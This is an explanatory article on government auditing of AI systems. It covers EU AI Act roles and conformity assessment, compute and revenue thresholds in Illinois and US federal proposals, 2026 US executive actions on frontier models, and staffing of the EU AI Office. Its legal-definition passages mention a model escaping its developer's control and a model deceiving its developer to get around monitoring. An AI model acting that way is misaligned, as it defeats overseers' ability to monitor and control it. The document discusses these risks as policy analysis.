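# Government audits of AI systems before and during use, and who is held responsible

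## What a government audit of AI is and who takes part

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system, or an organisation that builds or uses one, against stated requirements, and the auditor must report the result. In a government audit, a public authority carries out the check itself or requires someone else to. Audits are routine in finance, healthcare and food safety. They came late to AI, as Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI auditing*, and the people who now do "AI audits" include regulators, law firms, consultancies, journalists and academics, whose work varies a great deal.

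### The parties

In a hypothetical case, Company A trains a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Vendor B uses A's model to build a tool that reads CVs and ranks them against a job description. Employer C buys the tool and screens applicants with it, and C's recruiters mostly read the highest-ranked CVs.

A and B are both developers, because each builds and supplies a model or system. EU law calls a developer a "provider". B is also a downstream developer, because its product runs on another company's model. C is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. *Article 3* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines these roles by what a company does, so one company can hold several. If C had built the ranking tool for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer.

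The auditor checks the tool and reports the results, and the regulator enforces the requirements and can act on a bad result. The last party is the person affected, in this case the applicant, who has probably never heard of A or B. In *Auditing algorithms* (2022), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, observed that developers tend to know more about a system than the organisations using it, which in turn know more than their regulators or the public. An audit is one way to reduce these differences in knowledge.

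### Audit, evaluation, conformity assessment, market surveillance

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. B's engineers might run a thousand CVs through the tool twice, changing only the names the second time, and count how many rankings change. That count becomes evidence in an audit once somebody compares it with a limit fixed in advance and has to report whether the tool kept within it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation from verification, which it defines as confirming that a particular claim is true, such as A's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit can draw on both evaluation and verification.

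An auditor needs some independence from the people who built the system. Birhane and colleagues accept a team inside the company, so long as it is operationally distinct from the engineers who built the system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's check of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit. The distinction matters because a good deal of EU law falls on the boundary between the two.

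A conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. In the AI Act it applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, which carry the strictest duties. In some cases a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the purpose, examines the developer's quality management system and technical documentation under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, *Article 43* in the European Commission's text prescribes "internal control", which requires no outside examiner. B will therefore carry out its own assessment when the duties for hiring tools begin in December 2027. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the legal text, requires B to verify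 its own quality management system, examine its own documentation against the Act's requirements, and verify that its design and development process matches that documentation.

This hardly counts as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' test, unless B gives the job to a separate team. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) took the wider view in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, reading the Commission's original proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing "albeit in other words". They put stronger safeguards for internal checks near the top of their list of amendments. The wider sense is more useful for EU law because the narrow one would leave out most of the checking that happens before sale, although it allows a system to be called "audited" when nobody outside the vendor has examined it.

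Market surveillance starts with products already on sale and is carried out by a national regulator called a market surveillance authority. In *Market surveillance*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists sample checks of AI products, checks of their paperwork, and following up complaints. Under *Article 79* in the European Commission's text, an authority that finds a risky system in breach can require correction, withdrawal or recall, and can restrict or prohibit the system if the company does too little. Under *Article 82*, the authority must demand measures even for a high-risk system that complies with the Act if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. An ordinary auditor has no comparable power, because an auditor's findings cover only whether a system meets the requirements.

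| | Who checks | Against what | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone with enough access | Often no fixed standard | A measurement |
| Audit | Someone who must report the result | Stated requirements | A report for others to act on |
| Conformity assessment | The developer itself, or a notified body | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The CE mark, without which the product may not go on sale |
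| Market surveillance | A national authority | The AI Act, plus any serious risk that remains | Correction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### The organisation, the model and the application

An auditor of the AI in the CV case has to decide what to examine. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) divides the job into three parts, building on a scheme from *Auditing large language models* (2023).

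A governance audit examines the organisation. At company A, the auditors would ask how the company collected its training data, what it recorded about its design choices, and who is responsible when something fails. This type of audit needs the deepest access, to internal documents, premises and staff.

A model audit examines A's model after training and before anyone builds on it. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least its performance, its robustness to unexpected input, and how hard it is to extract training data from it. An auditor might, for example, try to get the model to reproduce someone's personal details. Mökander and colleagues would test only for characteristics that bear on a specific risk, carry over to later uses, and can be measured with existing tools. Those tools mostly can't measure discrimination at this level, because what counts as unjust differs between settings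 and jurisdictions. An auditor could trace a model's biases to its data and still be unable to tell whether a hiring tool built on the model will break the law.

An application audit does this by examining B's product. Auditors check whether the tool's purpose is lawful and within the uses A intended for its model, and then how its outputs affect different groups of people. They usually need only ordinary access to the running tool, though sometimes they need the input data as well.

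The layers depend on each other. Nobody can check whether B kept to A's intended uses unless A is required to state them, and B's records of what went wrong in practice should be sent back to A. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

Mökander and colleagues argue that A should be audited even if harm happens in applications, because some risks, such as those in the choice of training data, are best handled upstream, and because a developer remains responsible for what it can reasonably foresee at the stages it controls. That seems right, but an audit of A gives an applicant to C little assurance, since the same model could be used in a careful ranking tool or a careless one. The scheme also has no separate layer for C, so only the application audit covers what C's recruiters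 do with the ranking.

### Why nobody can audit "ethical conduct"

If a regulator sent an inspector to find out whether C hires ethically, the inspector could not yet do the job. An authority needs a stated requirement, a way to check whether anyone meets it, and the power to act when they don't.

The requirement is the hardest to get. Two people who agree that a CV ranking should be fair can still want incompatible things from it, such as selecting men and women at equal rates or giving each applicant the same rank they would have had if their sex were different. Mökander and colleagues note that statistical definitions of fairness are often mutually exclusive, so a tool can meet one and fail another, and an inspector who picks one is making a policy decision. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide advice but not assurance.

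(A written standard does not settle everything, either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which deals with software for interpreting DNA evidence, describes audits that one can read as complying with their standard even though they fail to achieve what its creators wanted. The result can be "audit washing", where a clean report lends credibility to a bad system.)

Many worthy aims can't be audited because an inspector can't observe whether they have been met. For example, an inspector can check compliance with "have a person review every rejection, and keep a record of it", but not with "treat applicants with dignity". Diakopoulos notes that some effects are also hard to audit because they take so long to appear.

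Auditors differ in their power to act on what they find. Birhane and colleagues surveyed 341 academic audit studies alongside work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability they were meant to produce. The UK regulators heard a similar complaint, partly because the people affected had no means of redress. A researcher who finds that B's tool is biased can publish the finding, while a market surveillance authority with the same finding can order B to fix the tool.

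An inspector has to distinguish the system's behaviour from the conduct of the people who make and use it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes a dispute that shows how easily the two can be confused. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face-recognition product on members of the US Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default setting of 80%, which real users would likely use too. The two sides disagreed about Amazon's choice of default and whether customers could be expected to change it, not about what the software did.

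The same dispute could arise over the CV tool. B's ranking might treat groups evenly while C's recruiters skip certain names on the list, or C might use the tool for a kind of job that B warned against. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, regulators care about the whole process behind a decision, including human review. The AI Act likewise places some requirements on organisations and others on the technical properties of systems. An inspector who finds a skewed shortlist at C can't tell from the shortlist alone whether A, B or C caused the problem.

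### Before use and during use

Checking an AI system before use can prevent harm that a later inspection cannot undo, such as a faulty tool rejecting an applicant. Auditors can also stage rare or dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen in real life. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

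Such a check cannot reproduce the conditions of use. B can test its tool on sample CVs, but it doesn't have C's applicants or C's recruiters. Applicants may learn what scores well and rewrite their CVs to suit, which changes the tool's input. Developers also update their models, sometimes weekly or daily, and the UK regulators warn that earlier performance figures may not hold after retraining. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

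Checks during use rely on records of who applied, whom the tool ranked highly and whom C hired. These records cover stages of hiring that a test of the tool does not. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview, which an audit that ended with B's ranking would miss.

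It is hard to identify the cause of a result from the live record because many things change at once. If C hires fewer older applicants this year, the cause could be the tool, the recruiters or a change in who applied. An auditor can easily hold one of these constant in a test before use, but can't rerun the year to do the same.

### From discrimination tests and product safety to AI law

Audits for discrimination began before audits of AI. According to Vecchione and colleagues, American civic groups worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document racial discrimination that no statute yet prohibited, and relied on the findings to persuade people. In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which people looked for housing in person, and the results influenced federal policy. Later researchers turned to correspondence studies. In a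 well-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious CVs each, varying the signals of race, and found that CVs that signalled a Black applicant got markedly fewer callbacks. The field of AI auditing dates from 2014, when Sandvig and colleagues published *Auditing Algorithms*.

The EU's procedure for auditing AI comes from its product law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces this approach to a 1985 Council resolution, under which many firms assess their own products and then apply the CE mark. A 2008 reform strengthened the system in which notified bodies check products before sale and public authorities check them afterwards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) shows that the AI Act takes its vocabulary from product-safety law, including the terms "provider", "conformity assessment" and "substantial modification".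 According to *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Act refers to fundamental rights unusually often for a law of this type. B will have to address discrimination, a longstanding concern of the civic groups, through a procedure that Europe developed for the safety of goods.

As of December 2026, the broadest regime in force is the EU's AI Act, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended in July. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of AI tools that inform employment decisions. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, provide for security assessments and inspections (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025). UK regulators can inspect algorithms under their existing powers in data protection, competition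 and financial services. In the United States, the FRONTIER bill, which is not law, would provide for government-licensed private auditors.

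## Deciding which systems are audited, and at what point

No authority can audit every AI system, so each law needs a rule for choosing which ones to audit. Existing laws and bills select systems by what people use them for, by the size of the model or its developer, or after an event such as an accident, a complaint or a major change to the system. An authority that selects by use or size can audit a system before it has affected anyone, while one that waits for an event will usually audit after release.

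In the CV case, these rules pick out different companies. EU law covers B's tool because employers use it for hiring. The American laws on frontier models cover A if its model is big enough, whether or not it is used for hiring. If a rejected applicant complained, an inspector would probably go to C first.

### Selecting by use

Annex III of the AI Act lists the stand-alone uses that make a system high-risk. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. The employment area includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, such as B's tool. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as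 a medical device. The July 2026 amendment narrowed this second group. A system that only assists users or improves performance is no longer automatically a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety.

The amendment postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to White & Case, this was to give businesses more time with technical standards and guidelines, many of which don't exist yet. Smaller companies get simpler paperwork, but B's tool stays on the list even if B is small.

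Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system that goes on sale before the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes.) So if B starts selling in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, C can go on ranking applicants with the tool for years without anyone doing a conformity assessment. The rule spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives vendors a reason to launch just before the deadline and put off improvements. It is unclear how B should treat a new version of A's model, which might change the rankings even though B has altered nothing itself.

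A list of uses has other gaps. It covers only the uses that legislators thought of and agreed on. Software that helps private landlords choose tenants isn't on the EU list, for example, unless it scores their credit. Developers also decide first whether a listed system is exempt, because Article 6 lets them exempt one that poses no significant risk, such as a system that does only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so B can't use it. The list doesn't cover A, since a general-purpose model has no particular use until someone builds on it.

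### Selecting by size

Legislators mostly decide which general-purpose models to cover by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and using it doesn't require prior agreement on what a model can do. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold because of its capabilities.

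The American threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Illinois adopted it in SB 315, which was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the heavier duties, including a yearly outside audit from 2028, apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model above the threshold and had, with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California and New York have similar laws without the audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus, at least on making developers publish safety frameworks.

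A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, July 2026 text), uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds two tiers of developer, based on revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer has taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has taken more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor. Developers below both tiers would still have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents.

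| | Training operations | Company size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | Over 10²⁵, or designation by the Commission | No minimum | In force |
| Illinois SB 315, heavier duties | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER bill, "large" | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Bill |
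| FRONTIER bill, "very large" | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Bill |

Because the FRONTIER tiers join their criteria with "and", a laboratory that spent $3 billion on a model but sold nothing for three years would fall outside even the lower tier because it had no revenue. The Illinois audit wouldn't apply to it either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, avoids this gap by using "or". Its proposed rules would apply above 10²⁵ operations to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

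The Illinois law and the FRONTIER bill both address catastrophic risk and define it in nearly the same way, as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control. A developer could therefore pass every audit under these rules even if its model were useless for fair hiring.

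### What a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses

In December 2026 Anthropic published evidence that the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is already too high. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below it, including some that had advanced the frontier. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone could miss strong models, and that reliance on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

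The FRONTIER bill counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification that the developer applies later. This stops a developer from avoiding the limit by training a model to just below it and doing the rest afterwards, but it wouldn't bring in the Claude models. Anthropic had clarified that its figures already include the later training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there guessed that several of the Opus models fall below the limit and that Mythos and Fable, the strongest Claude models, may be above it. Anthropic's statement is compatible with this guess but doesn't name the models.

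The bill also lets the regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce, raise the threshold but not lower it. This is odd, because the Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, for instance, a capability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year. The law would then no longer cover a new model with that capability, even though it would be no safer, and only Congress could change that.

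Efficient training is probably the most important way for a model to stay below the limit, but there are others. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one ("distillation"), and the bill's definition doesn't mention the operations used to train the large one. A developer can also get more from a finished model by giving it better tools or running it longer on each task, neither of which counts as training. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10²⁵, the total is over the limit, but it's unclear under the bill whether either company is a "frontier developer", since neither performed 10²⁶ operations itself.

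Every leading laboratory will probably exceed the threshold at least once, which brings the company under the bill but not all of its models. A company that has trained one frontier model becomes a frontier developer, and from then on has to maintain a safety framework if it is large enough. However, the framework and the duty to report incidents apply only to its frontier models. If A's strongest product took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and caused an accident, the bill would not require A to report it, even if A were a very large developer with a bigger model on sale.

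Regulators also depend on training figures that they can't easily see. IT之家 reports that the big laboratories generally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and that McCandlish acknowledged a drawback to publishing Anthropic's. Before December, outsiders had mostly overestimated these figures. An auditor who wants to know whether a laboratory is covered would have to verify the laboratory's own count.

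### Lower thresholds and tests of capability

Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes a post by David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, saying that a draft bill from Anthropic with the 10²⁵ limit would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His worry is reasonable if the limit stands alone, because computing gets cheaper. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar complaint in August by pointing out that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, according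 to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A limit of 10²⁵ combined with a spending test would leave out most start-ups while still covering the efficient frontier models.

Regulators could instead select models by what they can do. A presidential order of June 2026 takes this approach for cyberattacks. According to Just Security, it directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score above which a model qualifies for review before release. Such a test would catch a model that is dangerous in cyberattacks however little it cost to train, but would miss one that is dangerous only in biology. Someone also has to test a model before anyone knows whether it is covered, and developers can't prepare for a limit they aren't allowed to see. *Five Questions the US Government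 Should Answer*, in Tech Policy Press, suggests keeping the detailed tests secret and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, that tells developers whether to expect a review.

A third measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November that laboratories use limits on loss, among other measurements, to pace their own development. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Kaplan also notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns skills such as writing code. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore leave out much of what makes a model capable.

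The EU's approach seems the best of these. Its numerical threshold is low and easy to apply, and the Commission can add a model that falls below it.

### Selecting by event

An authority can also wait to audit a system until a problem or complaint arises. It then doesn't have to predict which uses or models will be dangerous, and by following up complaints it can reach a tool that isn't on any list. This approach particularly suits small and old systems, such as the version of B's tool that C bought before the deadline.

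The coverage of an incident-reporting rule depends on what counts as an incident. The U.S. House bill would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy), loss of control over the model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, but according to Morrison Foerster, theft and loss of control count there only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If thieves copied a developer's model but hadn't yet hurt anyone, the developer would have to report the theft under the federal bill but not under the Illinois law, even though a warning would be most useful then.

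Many harms never produce a distinct event that someone could report. An applicant whom B's tool ranks 400th gets a rejection or no answer, and has nothing specific to complain about. The unfairness shows only in the records of thousands of applicants, which the applicant can't see. Whether a report is reviewed can also depend on who submits it. Under the FRONTIER bill, members of the public could submit incident reports, but the Under Secretary must review only those from developers and "may" review the rest.

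A substantial modification is a different kind of event because the developer causes it and can foresee it. In the EU, it requires a new conformity assessment unless the developer planned for the change in the original one. The FRONTIER bill defines it as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is nearly circular, since a developer must assess the risk after a change that makes assessing the risk necessary. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write proper criteria. These are hard to write because many small updates can add up to a different system even if none of them is substantial.

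These ways of selecting systems work better together. A list of uses finds B, a size threshold with a spending test finds A, and complaints and incidents find some of what both miss. None would reliably find a modest tool that has an unlisted use and treats people badly without their noticing.

### The United States in 2026

The American federal government began to review frontier models in 2026 without a law defining which ones. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding weaknesses in software, and the White House prepared an order in response. The Next Web reports that the May draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump scrapped the signing on 21 May, concerned that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

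The version that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, was much narrower. It invites developers to find out whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and to agree on "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that month, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that the review periods and other institutions could become something companies are expected to comply with.

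*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes two cases in which the government limited access to AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of technology abroad, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to do so. News came on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for general release. The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for such reviews in early August but declined to publish it.

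In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, also called the result a "de facto" licensing system. The framework was still secret, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, wrote both articles, so they aren't independent. The description still seems fair, because although OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request, it had just seen a competitor lose two products. It is less clear whether the description fits companies that the government hasn't yet asked for anything.

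This arrangement is worse for a developer than any of the thresholds above, because a company in A's position can't tell in advance whether it is covered. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must consider comments.

### Should a model need clearance before release?

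Under mandatory clearance, no developer could release a covered model until an authority had approved it. A power to block would instead let a release go ahead unless the authority intervened, so the government would have to act in time to prevent it.

The argument for clearance starts with the risk of irreversible harm. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Even without the weights, a few days of access might be enough for an attacker. Anthropic reports that Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A review period gives defenders time to repair such weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. A voluntary review, as Just Security puts it, cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Laboratories that cooperate today may stop when cooperation becomes expensive,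 and others may never start. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) used similar reasoning to ask for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits, though not for clearance.

The main argument against clearance is the power it would give to whoever grants it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party's national committee early access to a new model and refuses it to the other, or that holds up one release while approving another from a company in which the president's family has invested. Clearance also raises a constitutional problem. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should carry free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Delay would also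 hurt users and smaller companies that can't afford to have a finished product sit idle for three months.

The benefit of waiting is also uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, points out that finding vulnerabilities is often the easy part for defenders. Getting everyone to install the fixes is much harder, especially in open-source projects and under-resourced infrastructure, so a 30-day head start may end with most systems still exposed. A check before public release can also come too late if a developer's own staff have been using the model for months. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER bill address internal use for this reason.

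The worry about abuse is the most serious of these objections, but it applies even more to the current US system, in which the government has already shown that it will stop a release under unpublished criteria. The Center for American Progress itself concludes that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. That looks better than either extreme. A law could require developers to notify the government and provide access before release (and before extensive internal use), and let the government block a model on stated grounds, without making every release wait for approval. Routine approval would be worth more if tests were good enough to show that a model is safe, but at present they aren't.

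Proposals in Congress have moved towards a power to block releases, but differ in how strong they would make it. Anthropic asked for such a power in June. In October, however, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER bill and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

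Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on another bill, which would cover systems according to the type of danger they pose. Cruz said it addresses catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and a clause overriding state AI laws. In one version under discussion, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties still had no agreement and that a committee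 could take up the bill only in the session after the November election. If the bill passed with the clause on state laws, it could displace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place in 2028.

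## Choosing who carries out the audit

A government can send its own inspectors to audit an AI system, let the company assess itself and reserve the right to check, or require the company to hire a private auditor under public supervision. Between them, the companies in the CV case will face all three. The European Commission's AI Office supervises A's model, B will assess its own tool, and from 2028 Illinois will require A to hire an outside auditor if A is large enough.

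### Government inspectors

An inspector who works for the state doesn't depend on the company for next year's contract. The state can also give its inspectors security clearances and legal powers, which matter when the evidence includes a model's weights or its answers about making a weapon.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, where verifying companies' reports was costly, where the evidence was sensitive and where a few firms dominated the industry. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies collect evidence alongside the plants' own staff and then judge it.

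Frontier AI has most of these features. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests in which the examiner can see some or all of a model's internals. Private auditors under public supervision would run the tests that need only ordinary access and audit a company's governance and security. Under this division, government staff would test whether A's model can help someone build a biological weapon, and a private firm would check whether A's safety team has the authority to stop a release.

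The comparison explains how regimes differ better than it shows which ones work, because Stein and colleagues didn't measure how well any of the nine performed. They assumed that a regime is effective if its auditors suit the industry's risks. That is plausible, but much of what a legislator would want to know is whether it is true.

Government inspection usually fails because there are too few inspectors, as the EU's AI Office shows. The office alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

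Published figures for the office's staff look contradictory, but most of them count different groups:

- The whole office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* takes these figures from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.
- The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.
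- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, passes on a New York Times figure of about 40 for the safety unit, probably the same one.

The Commission has been trying to expand the AI Office for some time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 more people. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) put the expansion at 38 people, while Politis expected about 40 new posts during 2027. The last two figures probably describe the same posts.

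If the Commission fills the 40 posts, the two units will have about 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States may need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences, but they call this a rough first approximation. A panel of 60 independent scientists will also support the office, but its members aren't full-time inspectors.

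The July amendment also expanded the AI Office's work to include supervising AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, as well as systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. If A launched its own CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority supervises B because B's CV-ranking tool uses another company's model.

The shortage is partly due to money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the office's €46.5 million in funding with the UK AI Security Institute's initial £100 million, and identifies at least two people who left the office for the institute within a year. According to the New York Times report that Uuk summarises, staff and budget limits have already hampered enforcement of the Act.

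Government inspectors also answer to politicians. They are independent of A, but a minister may want A to succeed or want to avoid a quarrel with A's home country. Fortune notes that large EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. An inspector in Brussels who finds a serious fault in an American model can expect political attention that has little to do with the technical details.

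### Self-assessment that the state can check

Self-assessment is the cheapest option and the easiest to apply to many products. B's engineers know how their tool works and have its records, so nobody waits months for an outsider to learn the system. The state can then assign its limited staff to complaints and a sample of products.

The weakness of letting B audit its own tool is that B wants to sell it. How strict B is will depend partly on how likely someone else is to check. If the national authority examined one hiring tool in a hundred each year, B could expect its tool to be examined about once every hundred years. Complaints make an examination more likely for some products, but probably not for hiring tools.

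The EU nevertheless relies on self-assessment for most stand-alone high-risk systems. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who does the conformity assessment:

- **Biometric systems.** The developer can assess the system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law, or common specifications that the Commission issues in their place. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority does the notified body's job.
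- **The other listed uses**, including employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure. The developer assesses the system itself.
- **AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.** The assessment follows the procedure for that product. If a medical device already needs a notified body, the same examination also covers the AI requirements.

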